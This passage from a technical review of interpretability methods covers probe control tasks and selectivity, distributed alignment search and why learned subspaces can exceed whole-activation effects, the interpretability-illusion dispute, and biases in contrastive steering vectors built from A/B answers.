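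Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which reveals much about its part of speech.

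### A random network, and a change from "yes" to "True"

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) raised the same worry about DAS. They gave Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, a price and told it to say yes only if the price lay between two amounts. Using a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap, they looked for two true-or-false variables, whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one. At the best sites, 86 to 90 per cent of swaps produced the answer the hypothesis predicted. The model's own accuracy on the task was 85 per cent.

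They then ran the training on the first layer of a LLaMA-7B network with random weights, which cannot do the task. The subspaces scored between 0 and 69 per cent depending on the token position, while always giving the most frequent answer would have scored 66. At the better positions, the swap made the network output "yes" or "no" but did not make it choose correctly between them. Training could also shift the probability to "dog" and "give". But the score fell to 0 on every robustness check and on a second random network.

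In one of those checks, Wu and colleagues kept the trained subspaces from the Alpaca experiment fixed and changed the instruction from "say yes" and "otherwise no" to "say True" and "otherwise False". The best sites still scored 83 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the model itself. Scores across layers and positions had a correlation of 0.87 with the original scores, or 0.92 without the top three layers at the last position, where the scores dropped. That drop fits the other evidence that late layers at the last position hold the answer word.

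The result is a real success for a frozen test, but a harder test was possible. "Yes" and "True" are both affirmative, and both meant that the price was in range, so a direction for affirmative answers in general might also pass. Instructing the model to say "no" for prices in range would have ruled that out.

### How CausalGym measures an effect

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) turned the "dog" and "give" check into a standard control. Its benchmark has 29 English grammar tasks, 28 of them adapted from SyntaxGym, an earlier collection of tests for language models. Each task has pairs of grammatical sentence openings that differ in one place and so call for different next words. For example, "John walked because" calls for "he", and "Jane walked because" calls for "she". Other tasks cover subject-verb agreement, words such as "any" that need a negation, and sentences that mislead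 the reader about their structure. *CausalGym* tested nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order.

Each method in the benchmark supplies one direction $a$, a vector of length 1. The experimenter then performs the DAS swap between a base sentence and a source sentence, using the line along $a$ as the subspace. DAS learns $a$ by making the source's word more probable after the swap. A linear probe, the difference in means and linear discriminant analysis (LDA, a difference in means corrected for how the activations spread) find $a$ from activations and class labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering use only activations, and a random direction serves as a baseline. Each task has 400 training examples and 100 test examples.

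The score is a log odds-ratio. Let $y_b$ be the base sentence's word, $y_s$ the source's word, $p$ the probability on the base sentence before the swap and $p'$ the probability after it:

$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b)}{p(y_s)}\cdot\frac{p'(y_s)}{p'(y_b)}\right).$$

As an invented example, suppose "he" has probability 0.60 and "she" 0.10 before the swap, and "he" has 0.05 and "she" 0.50 after it. "He" is 6 times as likely as "she" before the swap, and "she" is 10 times as likely as "he" after it. Multiplying these gives 60, whose natural logarithm is about 4.1. This score is the change in the logit difference between the two words, and 0 means the swap had no effect. For each task, Arora and colleagues take the score of the best-scoring part of the sentence in each layer and average these scores over layers.

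### "Dog" and "give"

The control keeps the sentences and the division into two classes but changes the target words. In the pronoun task, "dog" replaces "he" and "give" replaces "she", so a swap from a Jane sentence into a John sentence now counts as a success if it raises "give" over "dog". DAS trains a new direction for these targets. Selectivity is the score on the real words minus the score on the control words. These are the averages over all 29 tasks for the largest model:

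| Method (Pythia 6.9B) | Log odds-ratio | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| k-means | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| PCA | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| LDA | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS scores much higher on the real words, with 9.95 against 3.42. A score of 9.95 multiplies the odds by about 21,000, and a score of 3.42 by about 31. But the selectivity of DAS is 2.48, so at the sites where it did best on the real words, it must also have scored at least 7.47 on average with "dog" and "give". This is a stronger demonstration than the one on the random network, because the log odds-ratio measures only how much the swap favours one word over the other. In the random network, the swap made both words likely without favouring either.

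On some tasks the control removed nearly all of DAS's score. In the task that contrasts "ever" with "never" after a subject such as "No consultant" or "The consultant", DAS scored 14.01 on the real words but had a selectivity of only 0.73. The score fell much less in the "he" and "she" task, from 4.18 to 3.15. DAS still had the higher selectivity on 10 of the 29 tasks, most of them about misleading sentences and subordinate clauses.

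In this comparison, DAS was more selective than the probe only in the three smallest models, which have up to 70 million parameters. The probe was more selective in all the larger ones, and from 1.4 billion parameters the difference in means also beat DAS. Arora and colleagues conclude that access to the model's outputs during training accounts for much of DAS's advantage. Tanyel and Ayvaz later reanalysed the benchmark and also attributed this advantage largely to the training objective.

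### Why selectivity can exceed the raw score

The probe's selectivity of 3.79 is higher than its raw score of 3.42 because selectivity is the raw score minus the control score, and the control score can be negative. A swap towards the Jane sentence may raise "dog" over "give" instead of the reverse, which makes the control score negative. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the probe's selectivity was higher than its raw score in 15 of the 29 tasks.

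The largest jump came from pairing sentences such as "What the young man did was", where the next word should be a verb like "make", with sentences such as "What the young man ate was", where it should be "for". The probe scored 4.53 on the real words but had a selectivity of 10.39. Replacing the whole activation, which involves no training, gave 5.81 and 12.71, so the negative score on the control comes from how the model ordinarily treats these sentences, not from how the probe was fitted. The score is probably negative because "give" is itself a verb. If the control replaced "make" with "dog" and "for" with "give", any swap that turned an "ate" sentence into a "did" sentence would raise "give" over "dog", the opposite of the control's target.

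The control changes the output words but not the division into classes. The probe, the difference in means and LDA use only that division, and PCA and k-means don't use the classes at all, so by definition all five methods return the same direction for "dog" and "give" as for "he" and "she". Exchanging the two control words would reverse the sign of their control score at every site. For these methods, the gap between the two columns therefore reflects how the model happens to treat two particular words. Only for DAS does it measure a capacity to fit arbitrary targets. Without the two tasks built on "What the young man did was", the probe's lead over DAS in selectivity shrinks from 1.31 to 0.80.

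Selectivity also depends on the order of the calculation. Arora and colleagues subtract the control score at every site first, then pick the part of the sentence with the largest difference in each layer. Suppose DAS scores 9 and 5 at two sites in the same layer on the real words, and 8 and 1 on the control. Its raw score is 9, from the first site, where the difference is only 1. Its selectivity is 4, from the second site. The published selectivity may therefore overstate how far DAS beats the control at the sites that give its raw scores.

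### From "he" and "she" to "him" and "her"

The control shows that DAS can fit arbitrary words, but not whether a direction learned on "he" and "she" also affects "him" and "her". For DAS, the control trains a new direction on the unrelated words instead of testing the old one on them. The other methods keep the same direction, but the control tests it on words that a gender direction should not affect. A direction that only raises the probability of "she" relative to "he" could therefore have the same selectivity as one that changes the gender of every later pronoun.

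To tell these apart, a researcher has to freeze the direction and apply it in sentences that require related words. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) came close to this, using CausalGym's intervention and score. They studied sentences in which a phrase appears earlier than its usual position. In "I know who the man liked", the object of "liked" has already appeared as "who", so a full stop can follow. "I know that the man liked" still needs an object such as "him".

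The contrasting answer words vary between constructions. A direct question contrasts a question mark with "him", while a sentence like "Who the man liked was the boy" contrasts "was" with "it". Boguraev and colleagues trained directions on some constructions and tested them on others without further training. The effects transferred well in Pythia 1.4B, and the two larger models they tried gave similar results. Transfer was particularly strong into the construction with "was" and "it", and weaker into embedded questions and restrictive relative clauses.

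They also ran a control that keeps the answer words but removes the grammatical property. "The man ran" can end in a full stop and "the man liked" needs an object such as "him", but neither sentence contains a displaced phrase. If the trained directions only raised the probability of the full stop relative to "him", they should work here as well. The directions had significantly less effect at every position in these single-clause sentences.

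This evidence is weaker before the verb than at the verb, because the two control sentences differ until then only in irrelevant ways, such as "last night" versus "yesterday". A swap there may barely change the activation, whichever words the direction promotes. At the verb the sentences do differ, and the result held there too. Several constructions also share the full stop or "him" as an answer, so the answer words did not always change completely. Still, this design tests the variable claim much more directly than "dog" and "give" do.

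### What a high control score does to the original finding

The original finding can still be true when the control score is high. A model may well have a gender variable that DAS finds when trained on "he" and "she", and also another direction that DAS can use to produce "dog" and "give". The control also relies on a real difference between the activations for Jane and John, without which DAS could not connect "Jane" to "give". The control direction only needs to overlap partly with that difference and partly with whatever raises "give" over "dog".

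The same defence exists for probes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. It reached 74.48 per cent accuracy on random part-of-speech tags, about 20 points below its accuracy on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe could have learned the random tags. Each word always gets the same random tag, so an activation that identifies the word is enough to look up its tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be described using the activations, which accounts for the effort of learning the labels as well as the final accuracy.

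If DAS can reach 7 or 8 with the control's unrelated words, then a score of 10 on "ever" and "never" is weak evidence that the model has a variable for negation. Stronger evidence has to come from tests that an artefact would fail, such as the ones that separated Alpaca from the random network. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) applies DAS to grammar in several languages and interprets higher odds as greater causal efficacy. Given CausalGym's results, the odds alone are not enough to support that interpretation.

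*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, presents control tasks as a baseline for probes, and recent studies adapt them to test for suspected shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a written chain of reasoning will recover the answer. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the true labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat the second control, by an average of about 0.28 in the Llama model and 0.26 in the Qwen model, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1.

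*Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles the labels of entire sequences instead. Its control probes stayed at baseline accuracy, for example 50 per cent on whether a count is odd or even, while the real probes were almost perfect. This result rules out memorisation by the probe.

### When the right word depends on the prompt

The "dog" and "give" control is easy for DAS in one respect, because every swap towards a Jane sentence has the same target word. Arithmetic is harder because the correct digit varies between problems. If a swap adds a carry to a column, the digit in that column should rise by one, from 3 to 4 in one problem and from 7 to 8 in another. A subspace that always favours the same digit will fail on most problems.

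Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, trained such subspaces on two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after the full post-training. The model worked through four-digit additions in writing. The two problems in each pair differed in whether there was a carry into the tens or hundreds column, and the swap was meant to change only that column's digit in the answer. Dalton used 1,024 pairs for training and another 256 to choose the layer, the position and the best of three training runs.

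On 64 held-out pairs, the swaps produced the predicted answer for one pair (1.6 per cent) with the first version and eight pairs (12.5 per cent) with the second. The first version also damaged other digits of the answer in more than a third of cases. The subspaces covered about half of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, so they were large enough to have an effect.

Dalton held out pairs of problems, not output digits, so the result is not evidence that a subspace trained on some digits fails on others. Scores on the 256 selection pairs were also low, at 3.1 and 9.4 per cent, so the subspace does not seem to have worked well before the final test. The carry may not be stored in one place where a swap can change it. Linear probes at the end of the prompt predicted incoming carries with 71 to 74 per cent accuracy, against 57 per cent for always guessing the more common value, but moving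 activations along the probes' directions had no more effect than moving them along random directions. Patching the full activations of eight tokens before the relevant step never produced the predicted answer either.

Training can also vary the output words from the start. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026), the researcher lists the possible answers separately for each prompt, for example the labels X, C, P and A for one question and K, B, Q and D for another. As in MIB's test of the correct option's position, a swap should move the answer to another slot, whatever label is there. No fixed token can satisfy this objective across prompts. The target also comes from the probabilities that the unmodified model gives to the listed answers, so the researcher doesn't impose an arbitrary pairing such as "Jane" with "give".

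On the MIB benchmark, this method performed about as well as supervised DAS with the same amount of data. A version also trained for control did not need a source prompt and produced the requested answer in 94.8 per cent of held-out requests. However, those requests may have used answer words that also appeared in training, so a researcher would still have to test the subspace on labels kept out of training to learn whether it works for new words.

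## Why a learned subspace can exceed the whole activation

In CausalGym's published results, the median score for DAS is two to three times as high as the score for copying the whole activation from the source run, even though DAS copies only a single direction of that activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz point to a second case in work by Tigges and colleagues, who trained a single sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4B. It scored 109.8 per cent on a scale where copying the whole activation scores exactly 100.

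A learned subspace can have a larger effect than the whole activation even though it can't hold more of the variable, so a larger effect is not always better evidence. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that the excess comes largely from the training objective. Their explanation also involves the output tokens the experimenter compares.

The running example is a film review given to Qwen2.5-0.5B: "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". A second version has a negative adjective and verb. The total effect is the change in the logit difference between "terrible" and "great" when the whole input changes from one version to the other. Copying the whole activation at the last position after the last layer has exactly this effect, because only the normalisation and the unembedding follow. Copying only the direction that DAS learned there changed the logit difference 3.0 times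 as much, averaged over 100 test pairs. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8.

### The effects of the parts add up

Let $\Delta$ be the source activation minus the base activation, and let $w$ be the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the activation. For small changes, copying the whole activation changes the logit difference by $w\cdot\Delta$. Copying only the part along a direction $d$ of length 1 adds $(d\cdot\Delta)\,d$ to the base activation, so it changes the logit difference by $(w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$.

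Now take perpendicular directions $d_1,\dots,d_n$ that together span the whole activation. The parts of $\Delta$ along them add up to $\Delta$, and therefore

$$\sum_i (w\cdot d_i)(d_i\cdot\Delta)=w\cdot\Delta.$$

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, to a first-order approximation that ignores any change in the gradient along the way. So if one part has an effect of 3 and the whole has an effect of 1, the rest must have an effect of −2.

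A model with two numbers in its activation shows where the 3 and the −2 come from. Suppose that $\Delta$ = (1, 0), so the two runs differ only in the first number, and that $w$ = (1, 4.9), so the logit difference is far more sensitive to the second. We copy the part along $d$ = (0.77, 0.63), which lies halfway between the directions of $\Delta$ and $w$:

| Copied from the source run | Change in the activation | Effect on the logit difference |
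|---|---|---|
| The part along $d$ | (0.6, 0.49) | 3 |
| The rest | (0.4, −0.49) | −2 |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 1 |

Both runs have the same second number, yet copying along the slanted direction raises it by 0.49. That increase accounts for 2.4 of the total effect of 3. The swap leaves out the rest of the activation, which would have cancelled the increase.

### Why training selects the largest effect

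For a single pair of prompts, the largest effect that one direction can have is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(w\cdot\Delta+\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\right),$$

and the direction halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$ reaches it. This is more than the effect of the whole activation unless $w$ and $\Delta$ point the same way.

In practice one direction has to work for many pairs. Its average effect is $d^{\top}Md$, where $M$ is the symmetric part of the average of $w\Delta^{\top}$. The eigenvalues of $M$ sum to the average effect of the whole activation, and the largest and smallest eigenvalues are the highest and lowest average effects that a single direction can have. An objective that always rewards a larger effect therefore selects the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, while one with a target selects a direction whose effect equals the target, if one exists.

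DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, the negative log probability of the source run's answer. This loss reaches zero only when the answer has a probability of 1, which is higher than the probability in the source run. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss after the swap has matched the natural effect.

Minimising cross-entropy differs slightly from maximising the logit difference, and how much depends on the answer words. In one set of grammar tasks, the base answer was always "ever", to which the models gave a median probability of only 0.003 to 0.006. Lowering the score of "ever" still contributed most of the largest possible change in the logit difference. But it barely affects cross-entropy, because making an improbable word even less probable frees almost no probability for the right one. Here DAS relied much more on raising the score of the source answer. These tasks accounted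 for 27 of the 28 cases where DAS could have exceeded the total effect but did not.

### Two answer words share one gradient

When every pair of prompts contrasts the same two words, the gradient at the last activation is almost the same for every pair, apart from its sign, because it follows the difference between the two words' unembedding rows. In the thirteen models without a cap on their scores, averaging the gradients after aligning their signs gave a vector at least 0.9996 times the gradients' average length, which is possible only if the gradients are nearly parallel.

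The vector $w$ is then practically a property of the two tokens, and a single angle determines how large the excess can be. Let $\theta$ be the angle between this token contrast and the average change in the activation. The largest effect, as a multiple of the total effect, is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right).$$

The median angle was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives about 3.3. The angle, measured before any training, predicted the largest effect with a median error of 2.1 to 5.6 per cent, depending on the model. For the film review, it predicted 3.14, and DAS reached 2.98.

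The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between the average change in the activation and the contrast between the two answer words, at a median angle of about 40 degrees from each. DAS learned directions close to this one, with median cosine similarities of 0.89 to 0.98 per model. So a direction that DAS learns at the last activation from one pair of words is partly specific to those words.

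Copying along the token contrast alone has the same effect as copying the whole activation (the measured median was 1.000 times the total effect), and so does copying along the average change. Matching the effect of the whole activation therefore does not prove that a direction represents something more general than the two words.

Suppose a new pair of answer words in this example has the gradient (1, 0), so its logit difference depends only on the first number. Copying the whole activation has an effect of 1 on both pairs.

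| Direction copied | Effect on the trained pair | Effect on the new pair |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in the activation, (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Contrast between the trained words, (0.2, 0.98) | 1 | 0.04 |
| Halfway between them, (0.77, 0.63) | 3 | 0.6 |

The first two directions perform equally well on the trained pair but differ on the new pair. The third performs much better than both on the trained pair but worse than the first on the new one. The numbers are invented, and real unembedding rows for related words have more in common than these. The example still shows that the size of an effect doesn't determine how well it transfers to other words.

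### Changing only the loss

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the theory on 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. In 1,124 task-model pairs, a search for the strongest direction found one whose effect clearly exceeded the total effect. DAS with cross-entropy exceeded the total effect in 1,096 of these pairs. Its median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model.

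They then started from the same random directions but changed the loss to a squared error, which penalises any departure from each pair's total effect. The effects of the learned directions now differed from the total effect by a median of 3.0 per cent. The data, the place in the network and the kind of swap were the same, so the original loss must have caused most of the excess.

The whole activation's weaker effect does not seem to come from a second feature, the choice of noun, working against number. Some CausalGym pairs change both the noun and its number, for example from "senators" to "minister". When the pairs changed only the number, DAS still exceeded the total effect in all 84 cases. Changing only the noun moved the output by 0.00 times the total effect on average.

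Testing on held-out examples does not remove the excess either. On RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about entities such as cities, DAS exceeded the total effect on held-out prompts in 223 of the 224 cases where this was possible. A held-out set removes effects specific to the training cities, but if the answers are still "Asia" and "Europe", a shift towards one of those words works just as well for a new city.

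### Tasks with many answers

Suppose the answer words vary, so that one pair of prompts has both its $w$ and its $\Delta$ along the first axis, and another has both along the second. Any direction that captures most of one pair's effect captures little of the other's, and no single direction can capture more than half of the total effect.

A similar result appeared in a task where the model has to name the right person. In "While Jessica and Andrew were working at the store, Andrew gave a ring to", the answer is "Jessica", and replacing the second "Andrew" with "Jessica" changes the answer to "Andrew". When all the prompts used the same two names, DAS exceeded the total effect. With twenty names, which made 43 or 44 answer pairs, even the strongest single direction had less than the total effect in every model. The median effect of DAS was 0.15 to 0.23 times the total.

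But a larger subspace can contain more contrasts. With 16 dimensions, DAS exceeded the total effect in every model, by 13 to 60 per cent. Using many answers therefore limits inflation only when the subspace is small compared with the variety of the answers. A few extra answer pairs also didn't help when the contrasts were related. Single directions exceeded the total effect on every number-agreement task, including one with nine answer pairs, such as "have" against "was".

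Tanyel and Ayvaz did not test transfer to unseen answer words. In their grammar tasks with several answers, every answer pair in the test set also occurred in training. In their closest experiment, they trained sentiment directions on the film template, which contrasts "great" with "terrible", and applied them to other templates. Some of these templates had different answers, such as "happy" and "sad" or "Positive" and "Negative", and others had the same ones. The median effect fell to 0.83 times the total effect. In about half of the cases, even the strongest direction found on the film template no longer clearly exceeded the total effect. Whenever the answer words changed, the template changed too, so the drop cannot be attributed to the words.

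### Earlier layers and attention

At an earlier layer, copying the whole activation at one position may not produce the total effect, because the output also depends on the other positions. The right baseline for DAS is therefore the effect of copying the whole activation at the same layer and position. Tanyel and Ayvaz made this comparison at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence position in the six small models, and DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them.

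In the film review, copying the whole activation of "cherished" at layer 10 moved the logit difference by 0.09 times the total effect, while copying only the DAS direction there moved it by 0.86 times. When the researchers held all later attention weights at their values from the base run, 89 per cent of the DAS effect disappeared. Changing the DAS direction had increased attention from the last word to the verb, which copying the whole activation did not do. Across all positions, such changes in attention accounted for roughly half of the amount by which the DAS effect exceeded the whole-activation effect.

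Being further from the output words doesn't guarantee that earlier layers are safer. An early direction at another position can't add a token contrast directly to the last activation, but training can still find a route to the desired answer that ordinary inputs hardly use. At 4,300 places, DAS had an effect where copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even when combined with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 times the total effect.

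The target of the loss also affects whether a learned subspace's effect exceeds that of the whole activation. Subspaces trained with a squared error toward the total effect still exceeded it, because no single position normally produces all of the total effect. When the researchers instead set the target to the effect of the whole activation at each place, the learned effects were close to that value.

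A direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation without being trained. Outside the task with names, the difference in means and the average gradient had 0.88 and 0.93 times the effect of the whole activation, while the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times its effect. But the first-order theory is only a rough guide at these layers. DAS exceeded the maximum predicted by the theory at 4,894 places, mostly through attention.

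### CausalGym's ranking after a correction

In CausalGym, DAS beat the whole activation in 251 of 261 published entries, one for each task and model size. The other methods together did so in 112 of 1,740. In maps that Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt for six models, the whole activation accounted for none of this lead, even at the locations where DAS did best, so the lead is not evidence that DAS found a better location.

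They also found a bug in the released code that swaps the token positions of the base and source sentences. It affects 19 of the 29 tasks, where the code often reads or patches the wrong word. They fixed it and reran those tasks on the five Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. Difference in means rose from 0.58–0.78 to 0.96–0.98 of the score for the whole activation, and linear probes reached 0.96–1.00. DAS stayed at 1.9–3.7. The published ranking therefore understates the simpler methods, probably in the largest model too.

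DAS beat the whole activation in selectivity, which subtracts the score on "dog" and "give", on the median task in only the two smallest of nine models. But selectivity adjusts the score for a whole task, so it cannot show whether the network uses a particular position. In the task where "No" at the start of a sentence permits a later "any", DAS still had more than the total effect at "No" in layers 6 to 8 of Pythia-1B, while copying the whole activation there had at most 0.06 times the total effect. The information had already moved to later words, along much the same path that Arora and colleagues had described.

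The sentiment score of 109.8 per cent may not be reliably above 100. Three new training runs averaged 114.7 per cent, but the 95 per cent band ran from 85.0 to 137.4.

Benchmarks that count correct answers can miss an excess, because once the right word is ahead, increasing its lead doesn't change the count. In 317 of the 1,103 cases where DAS exceeded the total effect, both DAS and the whole activation gave the desired answer for every test pair.

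### The dispute over dormant pathways

Some of these excesses resemble what *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls an interpretability illusion. The paper starts with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. The network's hidden activation is $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed.

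Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Copying the source's value along the direction that weights the first two numbers equally changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5, as intended. The swap leaves the third number unchanged, even though that number carries the signal in normal use. Makelov and colleagues call the first number disconnected and the second dormant. The swap uses variation in the disconnected number to activate the dormant one.

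They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the same kind of naming task, with names such as Mary and John. They used DAS to find a direction for which name comes first. In one feed-forward block, copying the activation along this direction reduced the logit difference between the two names by 46.7 per cent, whereas copying the whole activation increased it by 8 per cent. The block's output matrix maps at least three-quarters of the activation's dimensions to zero. When the researchers removed the part of the direction in those dimensions, the reduction was only 13.5 per cent.

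*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". Its first objection is that a good direction can fail this removal test. In the toy network, copying the third number alone is clearly the right intervention, and it changes the output from 1 to 5. If the part of that direction that does not affect the output is removed, the output reaches only 1.8.

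The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues copy along the line that this part spans, which is equivalent to restoring its length to 1 and brings the output back to 5. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make matters worse, but the arithmetic shows the opposite. The toy network is still a poor test case, because the "illusory" direction also passes the rescaled test. The output depends on only one direction of the activation, so the removal step turns every direction into that one. In GPT-2 the output matrix keeps 768 dimensions, so the test can distinguish between directions.

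The second objection is that the effect in GPT-2 was too small to count as a discovery. The logit difference fell by 46.7 per cent, but the preferred name changed in only 4.2 per cent of cases. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so three components of this strength would together change the answer. A direction can contribute to an answer without deciding it, but a partial shift is weak evidence that a block stores the order of the names.

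The third objection is the most relevant to output words. In a separate experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair, for example to make the model complete a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Rome". Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction fits the trivial hypothesis that the model returns the one answer used in training. They expect it to fail on any other fact, and recommend training on many examples and testing on separate ones.

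The names experiment met this standard. Makelov and colleagues tested their frozen directions on sentences with different names, objects, places and templates, so the output words were new. A direction trained in the residual stream instead of the feed-forward block changed the preferred name in 74.8 per cent of test cases, compared with 54.8 per cent for copying the whole residual stream. A fixed preference for "Mary" could not have produced this result, since the direction had to favour whichever name the order picked out. They also found that DAS could overfit when the training data contained few names.

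Tanyel and Ayvaz connect the illusion to their formula. If the change in the activation is perpendicular to the gradient, copying the whole activation has no first-order effect, but copying only the component along the direction halfway between the change and the gradient does. The change is then disconnected, and the gradient direction is dormant if the inputs never vary along it. Tanyel and Ayvaz don't decide whether such an effect is an illusion or, as Wu and colleagues argue, evidence of hidden causal structure. They propose reporting how much of the effect the whole activation produces at the same place.

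That is useful, but it cannot identify the right direction. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful also exceeds the whole activation, reducing the logit difference by 140.7 per cent against 123.6. Meanwhile, the illusory direction in the toy network has exactly the effect of the whole. (Atticus Geiger, a co-author of the reply, is also a co-author of the later conference version of the paper it criticises.)

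### Flexible maps that learn the task

DAS uses a linear map between activations and the variables in the researcher's hypothesis. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) removed that restriction and proved that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently powerful map can align any neural network with any algorithm. With such a map, even a perfect match would not be evidence of how the network works. Researchers who allow more complex maps therefore need to trade complexity against accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues argue that there is no principled way to do this.

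Tanyel and Ayvaz report that Sutter and colleagues also noticed that even a linear map sometimes makes swaps more accurate than the network itself is on the task. They suggest that the map may have learned part of the task. In the Alpaca experiment, swaps at the best sites were likewise correct slightly more often than the model itself.

Models encode many features linearly, which is a reason to require linear maps. But Tanyel and Ayvaz show that this requirement does not prevent inflated effects, because a single direction already has a larger effect than the whole activation. They suggest also requiring that the network itself produce the effect at that place. This would rule out effects larger than the whole activation's, but not a direction specific to two words, which at the last activation can match the natural effect exactly.

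### Matching the whole distribution

Bao and colleagues (2026) also attribute the problem to the training objective, arguing that steering methods overfit when they are trained to maximise the probability of a chosen output. They propose a variant of DAS called CDAS. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, CDAS makes the same kind of swap but trains it to reproduce the source run's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

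This objective seems better for finding directions that generalise to other words. A swap that raised "terrible" far above its natural probability would no longer improve the loss. If the source run gives "bad" and "awful" appreciable probability, a swap that raised "terrible" but left them unchanged would not do well either.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also trained subspaces with this objective. At the last activation, the median effect was 0.91 to 1.06 times the total effect, depending on the model, so most of the inflation was gone. Individual cases still ranged from −0.15 to 1.95. Matching a whole distribution does not determine the logit difference between two particular tokens, especially when prompts in the same task differ in other ways that affect the next word.

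The improvement was smaller at earlier layers. Tanyel and Ayvaz looked at 4,630 places where copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect. CDAS produced a significant effect at 3,720 of them, compared with 4,300 for cross-entropy. The target for CDAS is the final output of the source run, so training still rewards it for producing that output from a place that normally contributes nothing. The comparison also scores each swap only on the task's two answer tokens, so it doesn't show whether CDAS directions work better than ordinary DAS directions for other words.

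## Steering vectors built from answer letters

Steering vectors made from mean differences avoid the training problem described above, but they can still encode an answer word if the two sets of examples differ in that word as well as in the behaviour. One popular method has this risk because it computes its vectors from multiple-choice questions answered with A or B.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced this recipe, known as CAA. They took questions with two options, one that matches a behaviour such as sycophancy and one that shows its opposite. Each question gave two prompts that differed only in the letter appended at the end. The vector for a layer is

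$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h(x_i,\text{matching letter})-h(x_i,\text{other letter})\right],$$

where $x_i$ is a question and $h$ the residual-stream activation at the letter. They then added a multiple of $v$ at every position after the user's prompt. The effect was largest around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion one.

In two-dimensional plots of the activations, those at the answer letter A always separated from those at B. From about a third of the way through the network, they also separated by whether the answer matched the behaviour. If the matching answer is A in half of the questions and B in the other half, any consistent difference between A and B cancels in the average, and the difference related to the behaviour should remain.

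### Balanced letters, uneven effects

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, balanced the letters in this way and tested CAA on 40 datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They measured how steeply the logit difference between the matching answer and the other answer rose as they strengthened the vector. In several datasets, steering moved this difference in the wrong direction for almost half of the questions.

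How well steering worked on a question often depended on which letter held the matching answer. Steering worked better towards B in a dataset about accepting a change of goals, and towards A in a dataset about knowing that you are a language model. When the options were "Yes" and "No", it tended to work better towards "Yes".

Suppose a vector raises the matching answer over the other by 2, and also raises A over B by 3. The logit difference then rises by 5 when the matching answer is A and falls by 1 when it is B. An ordinary preference for one letter would not have this effect, because it is present with and without steering and so drops out of the slope. Balancing the letters should have removed the vector's push towards A, and Tan and colleagues don't know why a bias remained. The difference between A and B may vary with the question and so fail to cancel exactly, or later layers may respond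 differently to the same vector.

The behaviour can be confounded with which answer the model already favours, as well as with the answer letter. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a fixed vector built to favour correct answers in Gemma-3-4B did so when the model already gave the correct answer more probability, but favoured the wrong answer when that was ahead. Vectors built from questions where the wrong answer was ahead pointed almost the opposite way from those built where the correct answer was ahead. Balancing A and B would not remove this dependence.

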